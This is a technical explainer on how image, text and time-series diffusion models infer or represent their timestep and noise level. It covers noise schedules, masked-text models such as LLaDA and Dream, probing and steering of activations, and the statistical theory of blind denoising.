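# How diffusion models represent their timestep internally: evidence from image and text models

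## What a diffusion model is told about its timestep

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces images, text or other data by removing corruption over many steps. Engineers corrupt clean examples by random amounts and adjust the network's weights until it predicts well what the corruption hid. To generate something new, they start with pure corruption, use the network's prediction to remove a little of it, and run the same network again on the result. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) used 1,000 steps per image, with the same weights at every step.

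The best prediction depends on how much corruption is left. A network given near-total static can do little better than output something close to an average picture, while one given a photograph with faint grain should leave almost everything unchanged. Most image models therefore receive the timestep, a number that determines how much noise remains, as an extra input. Most large masked text models do not receive a timestep, but their activations, the internal numbers that each layer passes to the next, still carry a signal of how far generation has gone.

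### Noise on images

Image models use Gaussian noise: for every pixel, the training program draws a fresh random number from a bell curve. One line covers the common schemes, in the notation of Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*:

z = a(t)x + b(t)ε

Here x is the clean image, ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1, z is the corrupted image and t is the diffusion time, which runs from 0 (clean data) to 1 (pure noise). The functions a and b make up the schedule, which designers fix before training. In flow matching, a family of methods that dates from around 2023, the schedule is a straight line: z = (1 − t)x + tε.

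Suppose a bright pixel has a clean value of 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the noise draw is −0.5. At t = 0.25, the corrupted value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 0.475. At t = 0.9, it is −0.37, and the pixel's original brightness can't be inferred from that value alone.

A flow-matching network learns to output ε − x, which for this pixel is −1.3. The sampler, the program that runs the network repeatedly, uses that output to step backwards. Starting from 0.475 at t = 0.25, it subtracts 0.25 × (−1.3) and gets 0.8. In practice no network predicts the target exactly, because many combinations of image, noise and time produce the same z. For example, a clean pixel of 0.2 with a noise draw of 0.75 at t = 0.5 also gives 0.475, but the target is then 0.55.

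Training pushes the network towards the average of the targets over all the combinations that fit its input. If the network also receives t, the average includes only combinations with that t. Otherwise, it also runs over different times, each weighted by its probability given z. A single pixel is consistent with a wide range of times, but a whole image has thousands of pixels that share one t, which together give the network much more evidence about it.

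### Masks on text

A word has no value halfway between itself and noise, so most recent text diffusion models instead replace tokens (words or pieces of words) with a special mask token. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA, from scratch in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. For each training text, they drew a masking probability s between 0 and 1, then masked each token independently with that probability.

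Suppose the text is "The ferry to the island leaves at nine on Sundays", each of the ten words is one token, and each token is masked independently with probability s = 0.4. On average four words are masked, but exactly four are masked only about a quarter of the time. If only "ferry", "leaves" and "nine" are masked, the network receives seven intact words and three masks, so the mask fraction is 0.3 even though s is 0.4.

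The gap between s and the fraction of tokens masked shrinks as sequences get longer. For ten tokens at s = 0.4, the mask fraction has a standard deviation of about 0.15; for the 4,096-token sequences used to pretrain LLaDA, it is under 0.01. Because of this variation, Nie and colleagues needed over 1,000 random maskings for a stable estimate of a text's likelihood when they masked tokens independently, but 128 when they masked an exact number of tokens each time.

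The network outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary at every masked position. The training loss counts only those positions and weights each text by 1/s, so a text drawn at s = 0.1 gets four times the weight of one drawn at 0.4. To generate, the sampler places a fully masked response after the user's prompt, which stays intact. At each step the network fills in all the masks at once, and the sampler keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. For instance, when moving from t = 0.5 to t = 0.25, the sampler masks half of the new predictions again.

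In theory the sampler should pick that half at random. Nie and colleagues found that re-masking the predictions with the lowest confidence often works better. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, it raised their base model's accuracy from 52.3% to 64.7%. During training, the visible words at a given mask fraction are a random selection, but with this method the visible words during generation are the ones the model predicted with the most confidence. This matters for anyone who studies the model's activations, because a training text and a partly generated text can differ systematically even when their mask fractions are equal.

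Unlike Gaussian noise, masking also leaves each token either intact or visibly missing, so an observer can find the mask fraction by counting. Noise changes every pixel slightly, and the observer has to estimate by how much.

### The quantities that go by the name of time

Papers on diffusion sometimes use "time", "timestep" and "noise level" for the same quantity and sometimes for different ones. Two cases show how far the numbers can diverge. The first is an image halfway through the 1,000 steps used by Ho and colleagues. The second is a 512-token LLaDA response a quarter of the way through 256 steps, with low-confidence re-masking applied to the whole response.

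| Quantity | Meaning | Image, halfway | Text, a quarter through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestep (step index) | Position in the sequence of denoising steps | 500 of 1,000 | 64 of 256 |
| Diffusion time t | Continuous measure of corruption, from 0 (clean) to 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Noise level σ | Standard deviation of the Gaussian noise | about 0.96 | does not apply |
| Masking probability s | Chance, set in training, that a token becomes a mask | does not apply | 0.75 is the matching value |
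| Mask fraction | Share of positions that hold masks | does not apply | 384 of 512, or 0.75 |
| Denoising progress τ | One minus the mask fraction of the response | does not apply | 0.25 |

Two image models can both be halfway through their timesteps and receive very different inputs. Ho and colleagues add noise in small steps whose variance rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last, and they shrink the image slightly each time. By step 500 of 1,000, the factor a has fallen to about 0.28 and the noise has a standard deviation σ of about 0.96, so the input is already mostly noise. A flow-matching image at t = 0.5 has equal weights of 0.5 on picture and noise. The value of σ also depends on how the image is scaled. Dividing the step-500 image of Ho and colleagues by 0.28 restores the picture's original contrast but raises the standard deviation of its noise to 3.4.

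The numbers in the text column match because the sampler unmasks exactly two tokens per step. They can differ under other settings. For the instruction-following version of LLaDA, Nie and colleagues split the response into blocks and complete them from left to right. With 32-token blocks, the first block can be complete when τ = 0.0625 for the whole 512-token response.

Some authors reverse the direction of time, and others measure it in different units. *Continuous diffusion for categorical data* (Dieleman, Sartran and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard deviation of the noise as t, so t goes from 1 to 300.

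A single timestep t for a whole text can also misrepresent how hard each masked token is to predict. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, point out that a masked token between visible neighbours is easier to predict than one in a long run of masks, although both have the same t. When they trained Dream, a 7-billion-parameter masked model, they weighted the loss for each masked token according to how many visible tokens were near it. Dream and LLaDA are the models that most studies of the subject examine.

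### What reaches the network

Noise conditioning means giving a model the timestep or noise level as an input. Sun and colleagues trace an early form to the first diffusion paper, from 2015. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced the modern form. Song and Ermon trained one network on a range of noise levels and fed it the current level, σ, through its normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range. The network learned the score, the direction in which a noisy image's probability increases fastest. That direction changes with the noise level, so a separate input for σ was a natural choice.

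Ho and colleagues kept the idea a year later and supplied the step index as a vector of sines and cosines, the same method that transformers, the standard design for language models, use to mark word positions. Nearly every image model since has done something similar. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, applied it to networks that treat an image as a sequence of patches. In outline, the network turns the timestep into a vector, called an embedding, and uses it to compute how much to scale and shift the activations in each layer. The adjustment is the same for every patch (see the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026).

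For five years few people asked whether the network needed the timestep as an input. In 2025 Sun and colleagues removed that input from a range of image models and found that most got only modestly worse, while some improved. A network without the input is called a blind model, but its sampler still follows a schedule and uses t to set the size of each step. Good images from a blind model therefore show that the network can make its prediction without being given t, but not that generation can work without a schedule.

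Masked text models had dropped the input without much debate. Nie and colleagues cite an earlier proof about masked corruption to state that LLaDA does not need the time as an input. Dream starts from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model that writes from left to right, and keeps its configuration. Ye and colleagues write Dream's predictor as a function of the masked text alone. The approach is still in use. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, kept the masked objective throughout the training of iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA. As with blind image models, the surrounding programs still use the time. The training program uses s to mask the text and weight the loss, but the network receives only the masked text.

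The timestep information a diffusion model receives depends more on the kind of corruption than on whether the model works with images or text. Dieleman and colleagues built a text model that adds Gaussian noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens. They gave it the timestep much as image models get theirs, by scaling and shifting activations after each normalisation. They also compared their design with BERT, an older model that learns to fill in masked words, and listed the timestep among the things their model needs and BERT does not.

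The most recent work examines the models' internal activations. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, July 2026) trained small predictors to recover τ from the activations of LLaDA and Dream, then altered those activations to see how the output would change.

### Reading and changing activations

LLaDA and Dream are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. Each layer reads these vectors, computes an update and adds it to them. The running sum is called the residual stream, and it carries what early layers compute about the rest of the text to later layers. In LLaDA, the stream has 4,096 numbers per position and passes through 32 layers. The model then predicts the missing word at a masked position from the final vector there.

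A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from these activations. They run the large model on many inputs, record the vectors at one layer along with the true value of the quantity, and fit the probe to these pairs. The probes of Rulli and colleagues estimate τ from a single token's vector. Since they don't receive the vectors at other positions, a good estimate means that this one vector holds information about the whole sequence.

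The usual score for a probe is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe explains:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of the quantity)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the mean has an R² of 0. If τ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 gives a typical error (the root mean squared error) of 0.29. At an R² of 0.5, this error falls to 0.20, and at 0.9 it falls to 0.09. A probe that scores 0.5 is therefore clearly better than guessing the mean, but its estimate of τ is still rough. A high score shows that a trained probe can extract the information, but it doesn't show whether the model's later layers do.

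To test whether a direction in the activations matters, researchers use steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and observing the output. For τ, Rulli and colleagues compute a layer's mean activation vector at each stage of denoising, then subtract the mean for the current stage and add the mean for another. If the model's predictions become more like those it makes at the other stage, the direction matters. Any large enough vector will disturb a network, so they compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

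Patching replaces a vector inside the model with one from a second run. An experimenter might run the model on a nearly finished response, save the vector at one position in one layer, and paste it over the corresponding vector while the model processes a response that is still mostly masks. The whole vector also carries other information, including information about the particular words, so experimenters sometimes copy only its component along one direction. An advantage of patching a complete vector is that the network itself produced the pasted values, whereas steering can push activations into a region that no real input reaches.

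### Three questions about the timestep

The evidence bears on three questions: whether the input reveals the timestep, whether the activations contain it, and whether the network uses it. The first depends only on the data and the corruption, so we can often answer it with mathematics alone. Researchers use probes to study the second, and steering and patching to study the third.

A network can use a quantity only if its activations carry it. In a blind network, which has no noise conditioning, the activations can carry only what can be inferred from the input. With noise conditioning, they may also carry a timestep that could not be inferred from the image alone. A network may not carry everything that can be inferred from its input, or use everything it carries, as the LLaDA response with 384 masks among 512 tokens shows.

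Counting the masks gives τ = 0.25, so the progress can be computed exactly from the input. The network does not necessarily compute it, just as it does not necessarily count the commas, though their number can also be computed exactly. A model that filled each gap from the nearest visible words could do so without counting the masks.

LLaDA represents the total at least roughly, since Rulli and colleagues' probes predicted it with an R² above 0.5 at every layer. This doesn't answer the third question, whether the model uses the signal. When they steered a layer near the end of the network towards a later stage, the model became more confident in its predictions, as expected if it uses the signal there. The same kind of steering in early layers had little more effect than random vectors, even though the probes also worked there.

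The model may still use the early signal, even though pushing on it had only a weak effect. After a push at layer 6, the probes' readings in later layers mostly drifted back towards their undisturbed values. The masks were still in the text, so later layers may have recomputed the progress from them.

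## How precisely a noisy image reveals its noise level

A few thousand pixel values are enough to estimate an image's noise level to within about 1%, even though a noisy image has no masks to count.

### Averaging over pixels

Each noise draw ε comes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its square has a mean of 1. The square's variance is 2. The average of d independent squares also has a mean of 1, but its variance is 2/d, so its standard deviation is √(2/d). An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √(2/d) = 0.026. In about 95% of such images, the average squared noise is within about 5% of 1.

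Suppose an observer has the noisy image z = (1 − t)x + tε and also knows the clean image x. For any guess at t, the observer can subtract (1 − t)x from z. If the guess is right, only tε remains, and its average square is about t². The observer can therefore try different values until the average square of the remainder matches t². The resulting estimate of t² has a relative error of √(2/d). Taking a square root halves a small relative error, so the relative error of t is 1/√(2d), and its variance is

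Var(t) ≈ t²/(2d)

Sun and colleagues state this formula for the noise-level posterior, p(t | z), the probability distribution over noise levels given one corrupted image. They assume that every t between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, and that both t and 1 − t are larger than 1/d. For CIFAR-10 at t = 0.5, the variance is 0.25/6,144, or 4.07 × 10⁻⁵, and the standard deviation is about 0.006, so the observer can be 95% sure that t lies between 0.487 and 0.513.

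| Data | Number of values d | Relative error of the noise level | Standard deviation of t at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch, 7 × 7 pixels | 49 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Time series of 360 points | 360 | 3.7% | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 1.3% | 0.006 |
| Colour image, 256 × 256 pixels | 196,608 | 0.16% | 0.0008 |

### When the clean image is unknown

The derivation assumes that the dataset consists of a single image, a drastic simplification that Sun and colleagues acknowledge. To test how much this matters, they treated the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as the only possible clean images. At each of five noise levels, they added noise to 25 of these images and computed the posterior using all 50,000 candidates. At t = 0.5, the variance was 3.70 × 10⁻⁵, slightly below the predicted 4.07 × 10⁻⁵.

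Most of the gap arises because the formula ignores the picture's contrast. Contrast shrinks in proportion to 1 − t, so a faded picture also indicates a high t. Accounting for this changes the denominator from 2d to (2 + C)d, where C is the average squared pixel value, about 0.26 for CIFAR-10. The prediction becomes 3.61 × 10⁻⁵. At t = 0.9 the measured variance is about 12% above the corrected formula, probably because several clean pictures can fit the same very noisy one.

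A denoising network has a harder task than this test suggests, because every noisy image in the test had its clean original on the list. For a new picture, the network has to separate noise from content using general regularities, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels. If two neighbours have the same clean value, their difference contains only noise, with a variance of 2t². The 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image form 1,536 such pairs. With half as many independent quantities, the variance of the estimate doubles to t²/d, and its standard deviation at t = 0.5 rises from 0.006 to 0.009. (The published derivation also uses differences between pixels of similar brightness. Carried through strictly, that route gives t²/d as well, and the stated t²/(2d) follows from the direct average above.)

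Not knowing the clean picture therefore need not make estimates of t much less precise, and a trained estimator supports this. Sun and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, to estimate t from a noisy image. The network has fewer than 30,000 parameters, far too few to store the dataset. Its typical error was about 0.01, the same as the pairing method would achieve on average over all values of t if neighbours matched perfectly.

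### The best blind denoiser is an average

Training pushes a network towards the average target for its input. Write R(z | t) for that average when the network receives t, and R(z) for the average when it is blind. Then

R(z) = ∫ R(z | t) p(t | z) dt

The best blind denoiser is therefore the average of the noise-conditioned denoisers, each weighted by the posterior probability of its noise level. *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues, 2026) proves the same relation for networks that output the clean image.

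The effect of the averaging depends on how wide the posterior is. In flow matching with a single possible image x, R(z | t) is (z − x)/t. If the posterior were split evenly between t = 0.4 and t = 0.6, a conditioned network would multiply z − x by 2.5 at t = 0.4 and by 1.67 at t = 0.6. The best blind network would multiply it by 2.08, which is wrong in both cases. But if the posterior is centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.006, the multiplier typically varies by 1.3% around 2, so the blind and conditioned outputs are nearly the same.

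Sun and colleagues calculated the average squared difference between R(z | t) and R(z), summed over all the values in an image. In theory this difference is (1 + C)/2, or 0.63 for CIFAR-10, at any noise level and image size. The squared length of the output grows with d and is about 3,900 for these images. In the test with 50,000 candidates, the difference at t = 0.5 was 0.56, about one seven-thousandth of the output's squared length. At t = 0.9 it was 1.8, about three times the theoretical value but less than a thousandth of the squared length. These figures describe one denoising step, and a sampler that takes hundreds of steps can magnify small errors, especially when the network predicts the noise.

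### Intrinsic dimension

A single known picture is the easiest case. Estimation gets harder when differences between pictures can pass for noise, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues work out how much harder. They write the noisy image as y = x + σε, without shrinking x, and measure the variety of the clean data by its intrinsic dimension k. To find k, cover all the possible clean images with as few balls of a fixed small radius as possible. If that takes N balls, then

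k = 1 + log N

A single picture needs one ball, so k = 1. A list of 50,000 pictures needs at most 50,000 balls, so k is at most 11.8. For data on a flat surface with m dimensions, k is roughly m times the logarithm of the surface's width divided by the radius.

Their result concerns the precision 1/σ². With high probability, the posterior's mean squared relative error for this quantity is at most of the order of

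1/d + k²/d²

The 1/d term is the error from averaging over pixels. The other term arises because, when the pictures vary, about k of the d units of squared noise in the image could equally well belong to the picture. The two terms are equal when k is √d, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. When k² is far below d, the variety of the pictures adds little to the error. For the list of 50,000 images, k² is at most 139 and d is 3,072, which explains why the single-picture formula worked so well in that test. The theorem requires k to be a small fraction of d and does not specify the constants, so it gives the scaling of the error but not its exact size.

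Kadkhodaie and colleagues illustrated both extremes with data from two Gaussian clouds in a plane, where they could write down the ideal denoiser for each noise level. Their program estimated σ from each noisy point, applied the denoiser for that σ, and repeated. With only the plane's two coordinates (k = d = 2), the estimates of σ varied widely and the program failed to reproduce the clouds. When they placed the same plane in a 500-dimensional space, the program succeeded. The other 498 coordinates contained only noise, and the average of their squares gives σ² to within about 6%.

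They found the same with trained networks. They trained one network on 5,000 points with two coordinates each, and another on points of the same kind padded with 98 zeros. The network trained without padding generated points that bunched together too tightly, while the one trained with padding reproduced the data. The zeros contain no information about the data, but corruption turns them into pure noise, from which σ is easy to estimate.

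An accurate estimate at one step is not enough to guarantee a whole generation run. The error bound for the run contains the term k³/d, so it is useful only when d is much larger than k³. For a CIFAR-10-sized image, k would have to be well below 15. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so blind models may still work when k is much larger.

### Measuring σ in photographs

A blind denoiser also provides an estimate of the noise level. If x now stands for the noisy image and f(x) for the denoised one, their difference is the noise that the network removed, and its root mean square is an estimate of σ:

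σ̂ = ‖x − f(x)‖/√d

Kadkhodaie and colleagues build their sampler around this formula. After each step, the sampler recomputes σ̂, uses it to set how much fresh noise to add, and stops once σ̂ falls below a fixed threshold. It does not need a list of noise levels in advance, unlike the blind models of Sun and colleagues, which still follow a schedule.

The estimate is too low when the data resemble noise. Suppose every coordinate of the data is Gaussian with the same standard deviation as the noise. The best denoiser then halves every value, and σ̂ is 0.71σ. If only two of 500 coordinates are Gaussian in this way and the rest are zero in the clean data, σ̂ is about 0.1% too low.

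As a check, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate σ from noisy photographs. It has four convolutional layers, with 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels between layers. Its estimates were almost perfect over the training range, from 0 to 3, and remained good beyond it. For real photographs, this is stronger evidence than the theorem because it doesn't depend on knowing their intrinsic dimension.

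They then used this small network to measure the noise in partly generated faces from a standard sampler, which gives its denoiser the scheduled σ at every step. The scheduled value was consistently higher than the actual noise level. With the blind sampler, the measured noise followed the theoretical prediction. The supplied timestep and the image's noise level can therefore differ during generation, even though they match by construction during training.

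Estimating an image's noise level does not require a neural network. In *Product of Gaussian Mixture Diffusion Models*, Zach, Kobler and colleagues (2023) describe the probability of an image with an explicit formula built from bell curves, which widen by a known amount as noise increases. The formula allows them to compare directly how probable an image is at different noise levels. They report reliable noise-level estimates as a by-product, and use them to denoise images in which the noise varies from place to place. Local estimates have to use fewer pixels, and a single 7 × 7 patch determines the noise level to within about 10% at best.

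### The limits of any estimator

*A Statistical Theory for Blind Denoising* (Shen, September 2026) proves that no method can in general do better than 1/d + k²/d², apart from logarithmic factors. The paper considers an observer who sees one noisy image and knows the exact probability distribution of clean images. For data of intrinsic dimension k, it shows that the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee, has this same order.

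The 1/d part applies to every dataset, because even an observer who could see the clean image would face random variation in the average squared noise. The k²/d² part comes from a dataset that Shen designed to hide a change in the noise. A similar case would be a collection of photographs that already contain film grain, with a grain variance of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, all equally likely. Adding noise with a variance of 1.0 brings the total to between 1.0 and 1.9, while adding noise with a variance of 1.1 brings it to between 1.1 and 2.0. Nine of the ten possible totals are the same, so even a precise measurement of the total usually does not reveal which noise level produced it. A collection with a larger k can contain more grain patterns and hide a larger change, up to about k/d.

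Estimation also works without low intrinsic dimension if the data are strongly log-concave, meaning that their probability falls away from a single peak at least as fast as a bell curve of variance 1/α. Shen finds that the minimax error is still of the order of (1 + 1/α)²/d, even though such data can vary in all d dimensions. To estimate the noise level, the observer subtracts the average image, computes the mean square of what is left, and deducts the data's known contribution.

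For example, if the data have a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25 in each of 1,000 independent coordinates, the mean square is 1.25, give or take 0.056. Subtracting the data variance gives a noise variance of 0.25, with an error of about 22%. If the clean data were constant, the error would be 4.5%. Full-dimensional data make the estimate less precise, but it still improves as d grows. The failure at k = d = 2 was therefore partly due to having so few coordinates.

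Real photographs do not cluster around a single peak, and no network represents their distribution exactly. Shen does not establish how the error changes when the distribution is learned or slightly wrong. Shen assumes that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every coordinate.

Chávez (2026), in *On the Asymptotic Redundancy of Timestep Conditioning in Diffusion Models*, published in June, uses an even simpler statistic, the average squared value of the noisy image. In the scheme of Ho and colleagues, the squared weights on picture and noise, a² and b², add up to 1. If clean images have an average squared value of C, the noisy image has

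a²C + (1 − a²) = 1 − a²(1 − C)

Solving for a² gives the noise level unless C is 1, when the average square is the same at every step. For CIFAR-10, Chávez measured a C of 0.256. The theorem assumes that each image's average square approaches a known C as d grows, and that the schedule is fixed and finite, with a different noise level at each step. Under these assumptions, the chance of identifying the wrong step falls to zero as d grows. The difference in mean squared error per pixel between the best blind and the best conditioned noise predictor also falls to zero, so the timestep is redundant as an input in this limit.

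The assumption about C is the weak point. If a high-contrast picture has an average square of 0.40 instead of 0.256, its noisy version at a² = 0.5 has an average square of 0.70, and the formula returns 0.40 for a². Extra pixels don't correct this error, because it comes from the picture's contrast. Chávez acknowledges that the assumption may fail for natural images, whose brightness and contrast vary as a whole. Shen shows that low intrinsic dimension does not remove the problem for statistics of this kind, although a method that uses the full distribution of the data can avoid it. The bound is also loose at finite sizes. If the estimator picks the wrong step 1% of the time, the bound still allows a difference of about 0.28 per pixel, out of a maximum of 1.

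### A time series that hides its step

Time series are a useful extreme case because they often have only a few hundred values. In *ANT*, Lee, Lee and Park (2024) added noise to hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition, for which their models use windows of 360 points. They trained a very small classifier with one convolutional layer of four channels to identify which of up to 100 diffusion steps a noisy series came from. The classifier was highly accurate under a linear schedule, in which the variance of the added noise rises steadily from step to step, but had low accuracy under a non-linear one.

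Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the non-linear schedule, which adds most of its noise near the end and so leaves most steps hard to tell apart. This fits the estimates above. An estimate of the noise level from 360 values has a relative error of nearly 4% even when the clean series is known, so steps whose noise levels are closer than that look much the same. Under Chávez's assumptions, enough data would separate any two steps with different noise levels, but 360 points may be too few. A larger classifier might also have done better, and the test counts mistaking step 43 for step 42 as an error even if the two noise levels are almost equal.

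Their forecasting results mostly follow the same pattern. They trained models with and without the step as an input and compared their forecast errors. On three of the four datasets with a linear schedule, the models did better without the step. On the four with a cosine schedule, which is non-linear, removing the step made forecasts worse on three datasets and left the error unchanged on the other. The error rose most on M4, where it doubled from 0.026 to 0.052. However, this comparison uses only one type of schedule for each dataset, so differences between the datasets could explain part of the pattern.

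### From the ideal denoiser to a trained network

The theorems describe ideal predictors, and the small networks were trained to predict σ or t. A denoising network is trained on a different task, and its loss contains no penalty for getting σ wrong. Theory cannot establish whether it estimates σ while denoising.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on photographs, identical except that only one received σ as an input, and found that they removed noise equally well. They conclude that the blind network, the one without σ, estimates the noise level almost perfectly. Its outputs are consistent with this, but a network could produce similar outputs without any overall estimate, for instance by estimating the noise separately in each small region. An accurate σ̂ doesn't show that the network represents the noise level either, because the sampler computes σ̂ outside the network, from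 the input and the output. Researchers have to examine a network's activations to find out whether it represents the noise level.

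## Why a masked-text predictor does not need the timestep in theory

Given the visible tokens in a masked text, the best prediction for the hidden ones is the same at every masking probability s. The best prediction for a noisy image does depend on the noise level, but a model that isn't given the level can still do well because it can infer it from the image.

### How the masking probability cancels

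Suppose the training program takes a clean text of L tokens and masks each token independently with probability s, producing a text z with m masks. By Bayes' rule, the probability that z came from a particular clean text x is proportional to p(x), the frequency of x in the data, times the probability that masking x would produce z.

That chance is zero if x disagrees with any visible token. If x agrees with all of them, the program must have masked the m hidden positions and left the other L − m alone, which has probability

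s^m (1 − s)^(L−m)

Every text that agrees with the visible tokens gets this same factor. Bayes' rule then divides by the total over all such texts x′, and the factor cancels:

p(x | z, s) = p(x) s^m (1 − s)^(L−m) / Σ p(x′) s^m (1 − s)^(L−m) = p(x) / Σ p(x′)

Suppose a dataset contains four timetable notices: "ferry leaves at nine" (40% of the data), "train leaves at nine" (30%), "ferry leaves at ten" (20%) and "ferry arrives at nine" (10%). The network receives "ferry", a mask, and "at nine", which fits only the first and last notices. If each word is masked with probability s = 0.1, either notice becomes this input with probability 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729. At s = 0.9, the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009, but it is still the same for both notices. The first notice is four times as common as the last, so the best prediction is 80% "leaves" and 20% "arrives" at both values of s.

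The masking probability cancels only if it is the same for every word. If the training program masked "leaves" with probability s but the rarer "arrives" with probability √s, the best predicted probability of "leaves" would rise from 44% at s = 0.04 to 78% at s = 0.81. LLaDA's training program masks all words with the same probability, so the result applies to LLaDA.

### The two proofs of 2024

Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, proved the result for a quantity called the concrete score. SEDD, an earlier text diffusion model, learned this score with the time as an input. The score compares two partly masked texts that are identical except at one position, where one has a word and the other a mask. It is the probability of the first text at a given time divided by that of the second. Ou and colleagues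 showed that

concrete score = (1 − s)/s × p(word | visible tokens)

For "leaves" in the example, the score is 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 at s = 0.1 and 0.8/9 = 0.089 at s = 0.9. Only the first factor changes, and a program can compute it without a network. The second factor, 0.8, is the prediction about clean text and does not depend on s. SEDD's developers had already found that dividing the network's output by a time-dependent factor improved results. The theorem explains why, since the network no longer had to learn the first factor.

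*Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual training loss, an integral over time, equals a sum over the number of masked tokens n, from 1 to the text length L. For each n, the loss averages the prediction error over the masked positions of texts with n randomly chosen tokens masked, and time no longer appears in it.

If the network receives a time, the loss averages its log predictions over the times that could have produced a given number of masks. If 256 of 1,024 tokens are masked under a linear schedule, those times centre on 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.014. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe the time as a smoothed version of the mask fraction.

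Their second proposition is that, with unlimited capacity, the network that minimises the loss outputs the distribution of the clean text given the visible tokens, whatever the value of t. This holds for any positive weights on the different values of n. LLaDA's heavier weighting of lightly masked texts therefore does not change the ideal predictor, although it can affect which errors a finite network makes.

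Both groups used their results to speed up generation. A standard sampler may take more steps than there are tokens, and many of those steps leave the text unchanged. A network without a time input then receives the same text again, so Ou and colleagues store its output and reuse it. By their formula, sampling a 1,024-token text in 4,096 steps takes about 906 network evaluations on average.

Zheng and colleagues also removed time from sampling. Their sampler unmasks one token at a time in random order. They proved that it is equivalent to the original procedure and measured speed-ups of up to 20 times. A masked text model can therefore generate without a schedule, unlike the blind image models of Sun and colleagues.

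### Images, masks and the width of the posterior

A blind image denoiser isn't given the noise level, so it averages the predictions for each possible level, weighted by the posterior over noise levels. It needs that posterior to be narrow. The same averaging formula holds for masked text, but the predictions being averaged are identical at every timestep, so the width of the posterior doesn't matter.

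The difference is clearest in short texts, where the fraction of masked tokens gives only a rough estimate of s. If three of ten tokens are masks and all values of s are equally likely beforehand, s has a 95% chance of lying between 0.11 and 0.61. An image model with such a rough estimate of its noise level would make large errors, but a text model's predictions don't suffer because the best prediction is the same across the whole range.

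Unlike s, the mask fraction can be counted exactly from the masked text, but it adds nothing to what an ideal predictor can infer from the visible tokens. In the timetable example, the best prediction follows from which notices fit "ferry", a gap and "at nine". Knowing that a quarter of the tokens are masks rules out no further notices.

### When random words replace the masks

Some text diffusion models corrupt a token by replacing it with a random one from the vocabulary. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that this suits guidance, which pushes the output towards a desired property, because the sampler can revise a token several times. In a standard masked sampler, a token stays fixed once it is unmasked.

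Random replacement leaves no mark on the corrupted tokens. Let s now be the probability of replacement and V the number of words in the vocabulary. If the visible word is the original, either the program kept it, with probability 1 − s, or the random draw happened to return the same word, with probability s/V. If the original was some other specific word, only the random draw can explain what is visible. The likelihood ratio in favour of the visible word is therefore

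(1 − s + s/V) / (s/V) = 1 + V(1 − s)/s

With V = 100, the ratio is 901 at s = 0.1 and about 12 at s = 0.9. Suppose the text reads "The ferry leaves at spoon", and the context makes "nine" 100 times as probable as "spoon" before the network considers the visible word. If these are the only two candidates, the best prediction changes completely with s:

| Replacement probability s | Likelihood ratio for "spoon" | Probability that "spoon" is the original |
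|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 901 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 101 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 12 | 11% |

An odd word is probably the writer's choice if the program rarely replaces words, but probably noise if it replaces most of them. If the position held a mask instead, "nine" would be 100 times as probable as "spoon" at every s.

For the same reason, s cannot cancel for whole texts. Candidate texts differ from the visible text in different numbers of places, and each difference divides a candidate's likelihood by the ratio above. With masks, s does cancel, because every candidate that remains possible has the same number of hidden tokens.

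Random replacement therefore resembles Gaussian noise on images, because the best prediction depends on the corruption level and the network has to infer that level if it isn't given. If a network could identify every replaced token in a 256-token text, the count would give s to within about 0.03 at s = 0.5. Over that range, the ratio for a 100-word vocabulary runs from about 90 to 114, and the probability for "spoon" only from 47% to 53%. The estimate of s gets worse when random words happen to fit their surroundings. Even at best, its error for a text of this length is about five times as large as for a small colour photograph.

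### Training with and without the timestep

Experiments on masked models agree with the theory. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, built a masked model called MDLM whose network could run with or without the timestep as an input. They found that the timestep had minimal effect on generative performance and left it out of their models for DNA sequences. Leaving it out also made sampling about twice as fast.

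Ou and colleagues took SEDD's network, removed the time input and had it output probabilities for the clean words. Their version, RADD, performed about as well as SEDD and converged faster. Because they also changed the form of the output, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the timestep.

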